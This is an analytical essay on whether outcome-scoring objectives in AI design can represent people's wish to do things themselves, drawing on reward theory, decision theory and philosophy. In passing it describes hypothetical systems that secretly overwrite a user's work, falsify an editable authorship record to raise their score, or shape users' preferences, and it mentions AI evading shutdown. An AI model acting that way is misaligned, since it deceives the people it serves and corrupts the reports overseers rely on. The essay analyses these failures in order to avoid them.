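# Wanting to do it oneself: whether an objective that scores outcomes can capture the human preference for agency

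## What it means to want a result and to want to bring it about

A preference for agency is the wish to bring a result about through one's own choices or efforts, and not only to have it. People knit jumpers that a shop sells for less, and they walk up mountains that have a road to the top. This preference matters to the design of artificial intelligence because AI systems can now do much of what people used to do for themselves, and designers usually direct these systems by giving them a way to score results. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the common practice in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human preferences and values, as inferring what people prefer, optimising for it, and counting the system a success when it reliably produces outcomes that people judge desirable. If the score covers only the result, letting people take part in producing it does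 not in itself raise the score.

### A family history

Suppose a woman asks an AI system for a finished history of her family. From her letters, photographs and taped interviews, the system can produce a book worth 10 to her (the numbers are invented). If she writes it all herself, the book will be worth 2 less to her and the effort will take away another 3, but having written her own family's history will be worth 6 to her.

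| | The system writes it | She writes it |
|---|---|---|
| The book | 10 | 8 |
| Her effort | 0 | −3 |
| Its being her own doing | 0 | +6 |
| True value to her | 10 | 11 |
| Score under an outcome-based objective | 10 | 8 |

An outcome-based objective scores only the final state of the world, not how that state came about. Here it covers only the top row of the table. A system that maximises it compares 10 with 8 and writes the whole book, which leaves her with 10 when she could have had 11. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) also argue in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* that handing an activity to an AI system may reduce the value people get from it even when the system completes the task successfully.

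The example doesn't show that people should write their own books, because the answer depends on the 6 assigned to her doing the writing herself. Without that value, writing the book gives her 8 − 3 = 5 and delegating gives her 10, so the value must exceed 5 for writing to be better. If it were 4, writing would give her 9, and delegating would be better. The outcome-based objective would then give the right answer, but only by luck, because it would give the same answer whatever the value was.

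It also shows that correcting one omission can be worse than correcting neither. The objective leaves out her effort and the worth of her own doing, which affect the comparison in opposite directions. A considerate designer who noticed only the effort would score the two options at 10 and 5, and the system would choose to take over the work by a wider margin than before.

She can also write only part of the book herself. Suppose the chapter on her grandmother accounts for 4 of the 6 points she places on writing the book herself, takes 1 point of effort and lowers the book's quality by half a point. If she writes that chapter and leaves the rest to the system, she gets 10 − 0.5 − 1 + 4 = 12.5, which is more than she gets from writing the whole book or none of it. The outcome-based objective scores this at only 9.5, so a system that maximizes it would still write everything.

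### Results, histories and the numbers attached to them

A state describes the world at one moment, and the final state, or outcome, describes it when the task is over. A history, also called a trajectory, is the whole sequence of states and actions that leads there. The finished book on a writer's shelf is part of the final state, while whether she spent the winter writing it is part of the history.

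A preference is a ranking. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) follows the usual practice of the social sciences in describing an agent's goals as an ordering of outcomes, in which A stands above B if the agent prefers A. A utility function goes further and attaches a number to each thing ranked, with higher numbers for preferred things. Not every ranking allows this. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate the classic theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which gives four conditions for a utility function whose average over uncertain prospects reproduces the ranking:

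- The person can compare any two prospects, if only to call them equal.
- The preferences do not run in a circle.
- Mixing two prospects with the same chance of some third thing does not reverse their order.
- For any prospect ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good.

The theorem fixes the numbers only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, so the 10 in the example means nothing on its own. Only the relative sizes of the differences between the numbers are meaningful.

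A reward function assigns numbers to steps rather than to whole prospects. In reinforcement learning, a system is trained by reward and learns to act in ways that maximize the expected total of these numbers, often with later rewards counting for less.

This mathematics allows objectives to depend on more than final states, so an objective is outcome-based because somebody chose to make it so. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over entire histories, which they define as sequences of observations and actions because an agent may not see the full state of the world. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) likewise let a designer rank trajectories, so that a task can include "the details of how a goal is satisfied".

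An objective *U* is outcome-based if *U*(*h*) = *f*(*s*) for some function *f*, where *s* is the state in which the history *h* ends. Such an objective gives the same score to any two histories that end in the same state. A process preference is a preference between two such histories, so no outcome-based objective can express one.

In the family's case, suppose the system could write, word for word, the book she would have written. Both books are worth 8 as books, and the objective scores both at 8. She values the one she wrote at 11 and the system's at 8. The difference of 3 (the 6 for her own doing, less the effort) is her process preference. Since it concerns her own choices and efforts, it is also a preference for agency. The objective therefore omits everything in the history that leaves no trace in the final state, including who did the work, who decided, in what order, and what burdens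 fell on whom.

The same distinction applies to control. The online post *consequentialism and corrigibility*, which discusses AI systems that let people switch them off, contrasts the goal that humans will eventually end up in control with the goal that humans will remain in control. A plan that takes power away from people and hands it back at the end fits the first goal very well but the second badly. No ranking of final states captures this difference.

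### Outcome-based objectives in current use

People do build systems that score only outcomes, and for respectable reasons. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) describe the "final-state evaluation" in τ-Bench, a widely used test in which an AI agent handles requests such as changes to an airline booking. The agent passes if the world at the end matches a target state, and any path to that state counts as correct. Keren and colleagues concede in a footnote that this check overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction, but they keep it because it is simple and others report their results that way.

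Training often follows the same pattern. In many tasks for AI agents, according to *RewardFlow* (2026), the only reward comes at the end, for success or failure, and every earlier action earns zero. *BIRD-RL* (2026) describes training agents to work with databases by rewarding only the final solution. The researchers chose this because when they added rewards for intermediate signs of progress, the model learned to collect those instead of fixing the problem.

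Some scoring methods for AI agents assess more than the final outcome. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSWorld-Pro* that a capable agent can reach the correct final state by undesirable means, and they split 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals so that a judge can follow the agent's progress. *Agent World Model* (2026) supplements the final reward with a small check that penalizes the agent whenever it issues a badly formed command. But these additions assess only the agent's steps, so an agent could satisfy every subgoal and format every command correctly while the person who asked for the work does nothing.

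"Process preference" has a second meaning in this literature. *ProcessPrefBench* (2026) defines process preferences as "reusable, user-specific standards for how work should be done". A woman who wants every chapter of her family history to quote the letters it relies on has such a preference, and a system could satisfy it by writing the whole book for her. Her wish to write the book herself is a different kind of preference because it concerns who does the work.

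### Five things that are easily confused

"I want to do it myself" can mean several things, and they call for different responses from a system.

Participation means doing some of the work, or making some of the decisions, that produce the result. A decision right is the entitlement to make a choice, whether or not one uses it. The woman could hold a veto over every chapter without ever opening the file. She could also write half the book while an editor settles every question of content, and so participate with little say. Wheeler and colleagues open with an invented character who approves four jobs by her AI agent with a tap, then hesitates when it offers to expand the notes in her therapy journal. The character could approve the journal entry too, so a lack of decision rights does not explain her hesitation. In their survey of 289 American adults, people often wanted the AI to carry out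 much of a task while they kept the final say, so they wanted a decision right more than participation.

People can feel in control when they are not. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) distinguishes the sense of being an agent from actually being a cause of what happens, and suggests that evolution gave people the feeling as a proxy for the real thing. For example, the system could invite the woman to write, thank her warmly, and then secretly replace her chapters with its own. This would be sham participation, because she would feel that she had contributed even though the result did not depend on what she did.

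Enjoying the activity is different from wanting the result or wanting to bring it about. She might love writing pages that end up in the bin, or she might dislike every evening of writing and still want to be the one who wrote the book. The cost of 3 in the example allows for that dislike.

Last comes skill. By the end she may write better, read her great-grandfather's handwriting, and know the family well enough to correct her cousins.

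Researchers do not always separate wanting a result from wanting to bring it about. In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) ask why people might go on taking part in work that AI systems can do well. One of their answers, the "normative or developmental" ground, covers a physician who must authorise a treatment, a student who works through a proof to learn from it, and people who value the activity itself. This grouping is harmless for their question, but it hides a division that matters a great deal when designing an objective, because only some of these goods can be treated as results.

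An objective that scores outcomes can capture skill, because the woman's abilities after the book is finished can be included in the final state. It can also capture enjoyment, with a little more work. Enjoyment occurs along the way, but a designer can treat it as a further product of the activity and add it to the score as well-being. A simple test is whether she would accept a substitute. If she would be content to let the system write the book in exchange for a writing course and a pleasant winter of some other kind, then she wanted skill and enjoyment, and an outcome-based objective with a longer list of outcomes would serve her well.

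Participation and decision rights are hard to treat this way. Whether she wrote the book depends on how it was produced, and no later state of her mind or abilities is equivalent to having written it. She also had the right to make the choice while the work was going on, even if she never used that right and the book came out the same.

The feeling of control is an awkward case because it is a state of mind, and an objective can score it as easily as it scores enjoyment. A system that maximised the score would then have every reason to produce the feeling by the easiest means, including the sham just described. Counting the feeling as a result is right only if the feeling is all she wants.

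### Three questions and four views

The problem divides into three questions, and answering yes to one does not settle either of the others. The questions are whether a utility or reward function can represent a preference for agency, whether people have such preferences, and whether an AI system can learn and respect them.

Whether a function can represent a preference is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on how much of the past the function can take into account. If the preferences meet the four conditions above, a utility function over whole histories always exists. Bowling and colleagues note that it can be turned into rewards by making the reward at each step equal to the change in utility that step brings. But such a reward depends on the entire history, and a system with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Abel and colleagues prove that some rankings of trajectories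 fit no reward function of the standard kind, which depends only on the current step.

Whether people have such preferences is an empirical question that is hard to test. When the woman gives up two points of quality, an observer cannot tell from this choice alone whether she values writing it herself, wants to gain the skill, or has misjudged how well the system writes.

Even if she clearly has the preference, learning and respecting it is a problem. The system has to find out whether writing the book herself is worth more or less than 5 to her, and it can't learn that from any number of finished books. It also must not change that value. If it persuades her to lower the value from 6 to 4 and then writes the book to her satisfaction, it did the right thing by her new numbers. *Constructive Alignment* raises the general worry that a standard based only on whether a system satisfies expressed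 preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that wins their compliance by shaping what they want.

Four competing views differ over what to do with the 6 in the example. One is that a fuller description of the outcome solves the problem, because the score can include the 6 if the final state records that she wrote the book. Another is that people value acting for themselves apart from results, a source of well-being that economists call procedural utility, so the 6 is not about the book at all. Sceptics reply that people want control only as a means to good results, or by mistake, and that the 6 would vanish if she gained the skill by other means and knew how well the system writes. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argues for a fourth view, that AI systems should protect human agency as a goal of its own rather than leave the matter to her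 utility function. Some who hold this view would measure agency by empowerment, the extent to which a person's actions can determine which future states come about.

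## The view that a fuller description of the outcome is enough

A defender of outcome-based objectives can reply that the designer in the family-history example left something out of the description of the outcome. Once the book is finished, the woman's having written it is a fact about the world, just as its page count is, and an objective that scores such facts can score this one too. On this view, a preference for agency requires a fuller description of the outcome, not a new kind of objective.

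### Putting the process into the outcome

The vocabulary for this answer comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that a person who maximizes can still care about the process of choosing, "including the identity of the chooser". He imagines a guest at a garden party who can see which chair is the most comfortable. The guest would be delighted if the host steered him to it, but he won't rush to take it himself. If we consider only where people end up sitting, which Sen calls the culmination outcome, the guest seems inconsistent, because he likes that chair best but doesn't take it. Sen's comprehensive outcome also includes how everyone came to sit there, in particular who did the choosing. The guest has a consistent ranking of comprehensive outcomes, and he chooses according to it.

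Moral philosophers make the same move on a larger scale. Act consequentialism holds that an act is right if and only if no alternative has a better outcome. Critics cite cases such as a doctor who murders a healthy patient for her organs, and the consequentialist can reply that the murder is itself a very bad part of the outcome. Philosophers call this consequentializing. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which is to take the features of an action that a theory treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences". Douglas Portmore later defended a similar programme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the attempt succeeds if the new ranking of outcomes yields the same verdicts on acts, or nearly the same, in every possible world. The recipe is easy to apply to agency. If it matters that people do certain things for themselves,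 then it is a bad consequence that somebody else did them.

Brown asked whether the recipe ever fails. He describes a moral theory by what it permits a person to choose from each menu of possible worlds. He then proves that a theory always permits exactly the best worlds, on one fixed and complete ranking, if and only if it meets these conditions:

- Agent neutrality: what the theory permits does not depend on who is choosing.
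- No dilemmas: every menu contains something permissible.
- Dominance: if one option is permissible and another is wrong when both are on the menu, the wrong one stays wrong on every menu that includes the permissible one.

Brown's condition of agent neutrality concerns a morality that gives everyone the same goal. A utility function belongs to one person, so it can include a preference for agency without violating that condition. If two sisters each want to be the one who writes the book, they rank the possible worlds differently, and each sister's function can rank them by what she did. An AI system that works for both must weigh the two functions against each other, as it would if the sisters disagreed about the cover.

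Dilemmas pose little threat to this view either. A woman might insist on finishing a piece of writing by her mother's birthday and on writing every word herself, and find no option acceptable when she can't do both. No ranking can represent that verdict, because a finite set of options always has a best one. But she will still end up doing something, and an assistant mainly needs to know which failure she would mind less.

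Dominance is harder to satisfy. Brown's counterexample is a theory that permits any option with at least 80 per cent of the well-being of the best one. Given options worth 100, 80 and 120, the theory permits 100 and 120 and forbids 80. If the 120 is replaced with 60, the 80 becomes permissible, even though 100 is available in both cases. Preferences about agency can easily violate dominance in the same way. Suppose a man would rather go without a jumper than have to knit one, but happily knits one once a shop sells them. He never buys one, but being able to do so changes what knitting means to him.

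A defender of fuller descriptions will say that "knitting because he had to" and "knitting although he could have bought one" are different outcomes. This makes the knitter's preferences consistent, but it would do the same for anyone else's, however erratic. If every outcome includes the menu it came from, no outcome ever appears on two menus, so dominance cannot fail.

Some philosophers reject the recipe even in ordinary cases. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) denies that it works for Kantian ethics or Aristotelian virtue ethics. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, argues that it removes what made consequentialism compelling in the first place, an outcome-based view of action that makes no distinction between killing and letting die. A consequentialist who counts the killing itself as part of the outcome has abandoned that view.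 This objection matters less in AI design. A designer scores final states because they are simple to check and has no need to defend consequentialism, so if the fuller description leads a system to help people properly, it hardly matters that "outcome" no longer has its ordinary meaning.

### Two histories with the same end

An outcome-based objective *U* gives every history that ends in state *s* the same score, *f*(*s*). Suppose *h*₁ and *h*₂ both end in *s* and someone prefers *h*₁. Representing that preference requires *U*(*h*₁) > *U*(*h*₂), but both equal *f*(*s*), so no *f* can represent it.

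A small exception arises when a reward comes at the end and later rewards count for less. If *h*₁ takes three steps and *h*₂ takes five, the final reward is worth γ³*f*(*s*) on the first and γ⁵*f*(*s*) on the second, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The objective can then give a higher score to the quicker route to a good result. When either a person or an AI system could do the task, the quicker route is usually to leave the person out.

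Now add a record of who did the work. Let *w* be "she" if the woman wrote the book and "system" otherwise, and let the new state be the pair (*s*, *w*). Define the score as

*V*(*s*, *w*) = *f*(*s*) + *k* if *w* is "she", and *f*(*s*) if *w* is "system".

The history *h*₁, in which she wrote the book, ends in (*s*, she), and *h*₂ ends in (*s*, system). Their scores differ by *k*, which can be whatever writing the book is worth to her, net of the effort. Her process preference has become a preference between final states, so *V* technically meets the definition of outcome-based.

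An outcome-based objective can represent a person's utilities over histories exactly when she is indifferent between any two histories that end in the same state. If she is indifferent, each state can take the utility shared by all the histories that end in it, and if she isn't, the contradiction above applies. Adding a record to the state helps because some histories that used to end in the same state now end in different ones. A designer can stop adding records once the person is indifferent between any histories that still end in the same state. If the state contains the entire history, it includes everything in the history that she could care about.

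But the record has to be true. Suppose *w* is an entry in a file that the AI system can edit. If the system writes the book and enters "she", the final enlarged state is the same as if she had written it. Both histories get the same score, so the system has a reason to falsify the file, which is an easy form of sham participation. The designer must therefore compute *w* from what actually happened. The defender's "fuller outcome" and the opponent's "history" then refer to the same thing, and the dispute over whether the objective is of a new kind is mostly about words.

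### What a reward for each step can express

A Markov reward function, the standard kind, depends only on the current step. It can distinguish some histories that end the same way, for example by rewarding each hour the woman spends writing. Abel and colleagues asked what it can't do. Their main example has two situations, two actions and a requirement to use each action exactly once.

The example also applies to a wish for agency. Suppose the family history has two chapters, and the woman wants to write exactly one of them, no matter which, because writing both would exhaust her and she would have no part in the book if she wrote neither. Let *a* be the reward if she writes chapter one and *b* the reward if the system writes it. Let *c* and *d* be the corresponding rewards for chapter two.

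| Chapter one | Chapter two | Acceptable to her | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | The system | Yes | *a* + *d* |
| The system | She | Yes | *b* + *c* |
| She | She | No | *a* + *c* |
| The system | The system | No | *b* + *d* |

The scores of the two acceptable arrangements add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the scores of the two unacceptable ones. The designer therefore cannot pick numbers that make both acceptable arrangements score higher than both unacceptable ones, even though the wish is ordinary. Discounting does not change this, because it only rescales *c* and *d*.

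Abel and colleagues give another example, a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it keeps going the same way. To see how common such failures are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable behaviours at a time, mostly for small environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more frequent as the acceptable behaviours grew less alike. This is a problem for wishes of the form "some part in it, never mind which", which accept very different divisions of labour. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward in a given finite environment or reports that none exists. However, they prove that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a reward that works in one environment may not work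 in another.

Bowling and colleagues identify exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. Besides the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the preferences must satisfy a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let *t* be one step, and let *A* and *B* be two ways in which things might go on after it. In terms of utility, the fifth condition is

*u*(*t* then *A*) − *u*(*t* then *B*) = γ(*t*) × [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)],

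where γ(*t*) lies between 0 and 1. What has already happened may weaken a preference about what comes next, but it may never reverse it. In the two-chapter case, let *A* be "she writes chapter two" and *B* "the system writes chapter two". If she wrote the first chapter she prefers *B*, and if the system wrote it she prefers *A*. The left side of the equation changes sign between the two cases while the right side can't, so no choice of γ rescues the reward.

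If the situation at chapter two includes who wrote chapter one, the designer can give a reward of 1 when the two chapters have different authors and 0 when they have the same author, so both acceptable arrangements get the higher reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Any reward for a whole trajectory can be split into rewards for its steps, provided that the reward function receives a different input for each partial trajectory. Each step's reward is the change in score at that step, as in the construction by Bowling and colleagues, so the rewards add up to the final score.

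Another recent paper, *RLAF* (2025), keeps only part of the history. It tracks a task with a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of stages as events occur. It uses the automaton to judge which of two stretches of behaviour is better, and trains a reward function on those comparisons. The paper proves that under certain assumptions this method comes arbitrarily close to the best behaviour for an objective that depends on history. An automaton for the two chapters would only need to record who wrote the first. But the comparisons come from the automaton rather than from people, so somebody must already have worked out which facts about the history matter.

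Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as a notation whose meaning is a preference, and they ask which preferences each notation can express. They mention a newer notation by Ávila Pires and colleagues that suits goals such as keeping a total within a given range, for example "Let me do between a third and a half of it." Another option is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic behaviours, some collection of Markov rewards can pick it out. For the chapters, one reward could count those she writes and another those the system writes, and an arrangement would be acceptable when both counts reach at least one. The drawback, Bowling and colleagues point out, is that any preference that needs several rewards must break at least one of their conditions.

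Theorists can also drop the per-step rewards. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) lets a person's evaluation be any function of the whole trajectory. The evaluation can then depend on anything in the history, but it becomes much harder to learn. If each chapter of a thirty-chapter book is written by either a person or the system, there are more than a billion possible patterns of authorship, and each might need its own value. If the person cares only about how many chapters she wrote, 31 values are enough. The fuller-description view therefore works when someone knows which short summary of the history the person cares about, but it doesn't help find that summary.

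### An AI system that stands by and never acts

Even a complete history of events does not capture the preference in the next case. A woman sails a dinghy alone across a bay with an autopilot aboard. In one version the autopilot would take the helm if she made a serious mistake, and in the other it would stay off. She makes no serious mistake in either version, and the wind, the course and every movement of the tiller are the same, but only in the second did her arrival depend on her. If she cares about that, she prefers the second version even though the two histories are identical.

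Abel and colleagues give a simple example of this, in which a good policy and a bad one differ only in a situation that never comes up, so no reward can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues rule out such preferences by assuming that a preference between two ways of acting must follow from a preference between the histories they produce.

One response is that she has lost nothing worth having. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be fully responsible for an act they could not have avoided, if whoever would have forced them never needed to step in. By the same reasoning, the woman sailed the boat herself, whatever the autopilot would have done. This is plausible for participation, since she did all the work, but much less so for decision rights, which consist largely of what would happen if someone used them. Someone who holds a veto and never uses it may live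 through the same events as someone without one, so anyone who thinks the veto is worth having cares about something that a history of events leaves out.

The defender's better reply is to include the autopilot's disposition in the description of the state. Its program is stored in a memory chip, and the chip's contents are part of the world, just as the wind is. Bowling and colleagues allow for this when they discuss goals that come from a designer, because the designer may observe more than the system does. A designer who can read the program can rank histories partly by what it contains, so the two crossings no longer count as the same.

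But with this fuller description, a system may not get the best result by choosing the best action at each moment. Suppose a safe arrival is worth 10 to the woman, plus 2 if it depended on her, and she has a 10 per cent chance of making a serious mistake, after which she gets nothing unless the autopilot steps in. An autopilot that would rescue her gives her 10 for certain. One that would stay off gives her an expected 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so it is the better choice before the trip. Once she has made the mistake, however, taking the helm yields 10 and staying off yields 0, so a system that chooses the best action at each moment will take the helm. Because it would do so, her safe arrival doesn't depend on her even when she makes no mistake, and she gets 10 rather than an expected 10.8.

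A standard reward function depends on states and actions, and the usual methods compute the best action from each state onward. A reward for *being disposed* to act in some way does not fit these methods, because the disposition helps only in histories where the system never has to act on it. The simplest fix is for the autopilot to physically disconnect itself from the rudder as the boat leaves the harbour. It then cannot reverse its choice, and any history will include the disconnection as an ordinary event.

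Few people would want that in a storm, and many climbers like having a rope. The numbers show only that a person can reasonably want it, and that an AI system could not learn this from an objective that scores only events.

### The mother and the coin

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either directly, because she cares about how the matter gets decided. Her preference is reasonable, but it violates the independence axiom, von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixing in a third thing. If she is indifferent between Abigail getting the treat (*A*) and Benjamin getting it (*B*), the axiom requires her to be indifferent between a half chance of each and a half chance of *B* plus another half chance of *B*, which is just *B*.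 The same holds for any expected utility: if *A* and *B* are both worth 1, the toss is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, which is no more than giving the treat to either child directly.

Redescribing the outcomes solves this. Let "Abigail gets it by a fair toss" and "Benjamin gets it by a fair toss" be outcomes in their own right, each worth 1.1. The toss is then worth ½ × 1.1 + ½ × 1.1 = 1.1, which is more than either direct gift, so the mother satisfies the axiom.

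In Machina's example, the coin then favours Abigail, and Benjamin protests that his mother said she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss again. His mother answers that he has had his chance. A household robot with her original preferences and no memory could not give that answer. Each time it saw the undistributed treat, it would prefer a toss to a gift and toss again, so it would never hand the treat over. The robot lacks what solved the two-chapter problem, here a record that the toss has already taken place.

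The redescription fits awkwardly with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which assumes that a person can compare all mixtures of outcomes, including one outcome for certain. The mother must therefore have a preference about getting "Abigail gets it by a fair toss" for certain, which means a fair toss that could not have gone to Benjamin. Such a toss is impossible, and it isn't clear what preferring it would mean. The same problem arises for agency. If "she freely chose the blue cover" is an outcome, the theorem requires her to have a preference about getting it for certain, although a choice that could have gone only one way is not much of a free choice. This strains the theory more than it refutes it. In practice, a designer can set the utilities using only prospects that are possible and ignore the rest.

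### Agency before everything else

Some people might give agency absolute priority, so that the quality of the result counts only between options that respect their agency equally. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters match. Dreier's recipe allows for it by giving a "lexically prior" weight to breaches of an absolute rule. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* similarly represents an absolute ban on lying as an infinite disvalue that each person assigns to her own lies.

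Treating the loss of agency as infinitely bad works badly, because a 1 per cent chance of an infinite loss has the same infinite expected loss as a 99 per cent chance, so someone who reasoned this way would not care which risk she ran. A finite bonus for agency cannot give it absolute priority once outcomes are uncertain. If the quality of a book ranges from 0 to 10 and writing it herself adds a bonus of *M*, then under certainty any *M* above 10 ranks every book she writes above every book the system writes. But suppose she can either write a worthless book for certain, which is worth *M*, or take a gamble in which she writes a perfect book unless, with probability ε, the system writes a perfect one in her place. The gamble is worth *M* + 10 − ε*M*, so she takes it whenever ε is below 10/*M*. With a bonus of 1,000, she accepts any risk to her agency under 1 per cent. A larger finite *M*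 lowers this threshold but never to zero, and absolute priority would require her to accept no risk at all.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces failures of this type to continuity, the last of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Continuity requires that, for any three ranked outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. If agency comes first, she ranks a good book she wrote herself highest, a poor book she wrote herself second, and a perfect book by the system last. Any gamble with some chance of the system's book is then worse than the poor book, and removing that chance leaves the good book, which is better, so no gamble is exactly as good as the poor book.

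If her share in the work can take any value between 0 and 1, a single score can't represent her preferences, even without gambles. For each share, a perfect book must score higher than a worthless one, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different shares can't overlap, because she prefers a larger share to a smaller one whatever the book's quality. Each gap must therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so there can't be a gap for every share.

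A fuller description of the outcome can still capture the preference, but scoring it takes a short list of numbers instead of a single one. Shakerinava and colleagues build on a theorem that Melvin Hausner proved in the 1950s. If a person's preferences meet all the conditions except continuity, a list of numbers can represent them, with each later number mattering only when the earlier ones are tied. Here the list would be (agency, quality). They extend the theorem to rewards that arrive over time, provided that past events do not change preferences about future ones.

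A constraint on average participation is an alternative, but it behaves worse. Suppose a designer tells a system to produce the best results it can while keeping average participation at or above some standard. If the woman does everything, the result is worth 8 and participation is 1 above the standard. If the system does everything, the result is worth 10 and participation is 1 below, so only the first arrangement meets the constraint. But a coin toss between the two meets it on average and has an expected value of 9, so the system will choose the toss over letting her do the work, which gives her an even chance of having no part in her own book. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constraints of this sort violate independence and continuity.

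Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, want AI systems to give shutdown instructions lexical priority over any task, so that evading them is never permissible. One could treat a person's request to take back a piece of work the same way. But absolute priority is hard to believe as an account of what people want in general. In Shakerinava and colleagues' planning example, the reward matters only where two routes are exactly equally safe. Such ties hardly ever happen in practice, so someone who gave agency absolute priority would almost never let the quality of the result influence her. A large but finite bonus for agency describes most people's preferences better.

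More likely, a person has no settled answer to how much quality she would give up to do the work herself. A fuller description of the outcome doesn't supply one. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who takes reward to capture all goals must deny that goals can be incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to a system learning from her, because she may choose differently on different days. Sen had already allowed for this, since people often have to choose before they have finished judging. For him, maximizing means only choosing something that is not worse than any alternative.

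### Whether the view rules anything out

The repairs so far have added an author, a menu, a program and a coin toss to the outcome. If a defender may always add one more thing, the view can't be wrong, and it may have little content. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this complaint formally in a 2018 online post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. For any policy, such as that of a robot that only twitches, there is a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which all the robot's actions are the ones that policy selects, and 0 to every other history. The robot is certain to get 1, the highest possible score, so it maximizes expected utility. An AI system that writes the whole book against the woman's wishes also maximizes some function of this kind. The existence of a utility function over histories that fits the wish to do things oneself is therefore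 very weak support for the view.

However, the theorems rule out some preferences if the outcomes are fixed in advance. Machina's mother then violates independence, and no Markov reward expresses the two-chapter wish. The theorems become empty when the theorist can redefine the outcomes after seeing the choices.

The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and later work, illustrates this with a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because heights frighten him, staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, and mountaineering to staying at home because staying at home would be cowardly, so his preferences run in a circle. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, which removes the circle. Anybody can escape any charge of inconsistency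 by distinguishing outcomes in this way.

Broome answers by limiting the redescriptions. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If turning down the mountains really is cowardly, and cowardice is a reason to prefer one stay at home to another, Maurice may treat the two stays as different outcomes. The mother may likewise distinguish between ways of allotting a treat, because fairness is a good reason to care how it was done. The robot's patterns of twitches count as different outcomes only if something makes one pattern worth preferring.

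The drawback is that the axioms can't be applied until one has decided which preferences are reasonable. Broome accepts this and uses it to argue against followers of Hume who hold that preferences must be consistent but that no preference for one thing over another is irrational in itself. He argues that if every preference is rationally allowed, so is every distinction between outcomes, and then no set of preferences would count as inconsistent.

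A designer could try to avoid the philosophical question by keeping only the records that help predict what a person will choose next. This would exclude a utility function fitted only to past behaviour, which can't predict new choices. But it would still include the effects of habit and error, because mistakes can be very regular. If people keep control only because they overrate their own skill, a record of who did the work will predict their choices well, and an AI system that gives weight to that record will be acting on their mistake.

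So the mathematics alone can't justify including the record *w*. Under Broome's rule, a designer should include it if and only if the woman has good reason to prefer the book she wrote to an identical one written by the system. Whether she has such a reason depends on whether doing something oneself has any value apart from the result.

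## The view that doing it oneself is valued apart from the result

Philosophers who think that doing something oneself has value apart from the result usually argue from imagined cases. They imagine a person who gets everything else she could want from an activity but takes no part in it herself, and ask whether she has lost anything. Economists have looked for this value in surveys by checking whether people with similar results are happier when they have more control over how those results come about.

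### The experience machine and the result machine

In the best-known thought experiment, Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), neuropsychologists stimulate the brain of a person in a tank so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses her experiences beforehand, but once inside she believes they are real. Nozick thinks we would not plug in for life, and he infers that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. His first explanation is that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. He adds that we often want the experience only because we want to do the thing.

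Nozick's tank example is an argument against the theory that only experiences matter. An AI system built on that theory would score the woman's feelings about her family history, and it might do best by giving her a convincing illusion of having written one. But most outcome-based objectives score something outside her head, such as a finished book, and the tank produces no book. A designer could therefore accept Nozick's argument and still let the system write every chapter.

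Nozick then imagines two more machines. The transformation machine turns a person into whatever sort of person she would like to be. The result machine "produces in the world any result you would produce" and also supplies her contribution to anything she does with others. It closely resembles the AI system that writes, word for word, the book the woman would have written. Her cousins can read this book, and the transformation machine can make her as patient and well informed as the writing would have made her. Nozick still finds the machines disturbing, above all because they live people's lives for them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

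1. With these machines, a person could have every result and every quality of character that her own efforts would have brought her.
2. She would still have a reason not to hand her activities over to them.
3. Some of her reasons for acting therefore concern neither results nor character.

Anyone who accepts both premises must reject objectives that score only results, unless the "results" include who produced them. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and Nozick says little to support it. He declines to go into the details of the result machine and suggests only that perhaps people want to live actively, in contact with reality. A sceptic can reply that people refuse the machine because they distrust it or dread having nothing to do.

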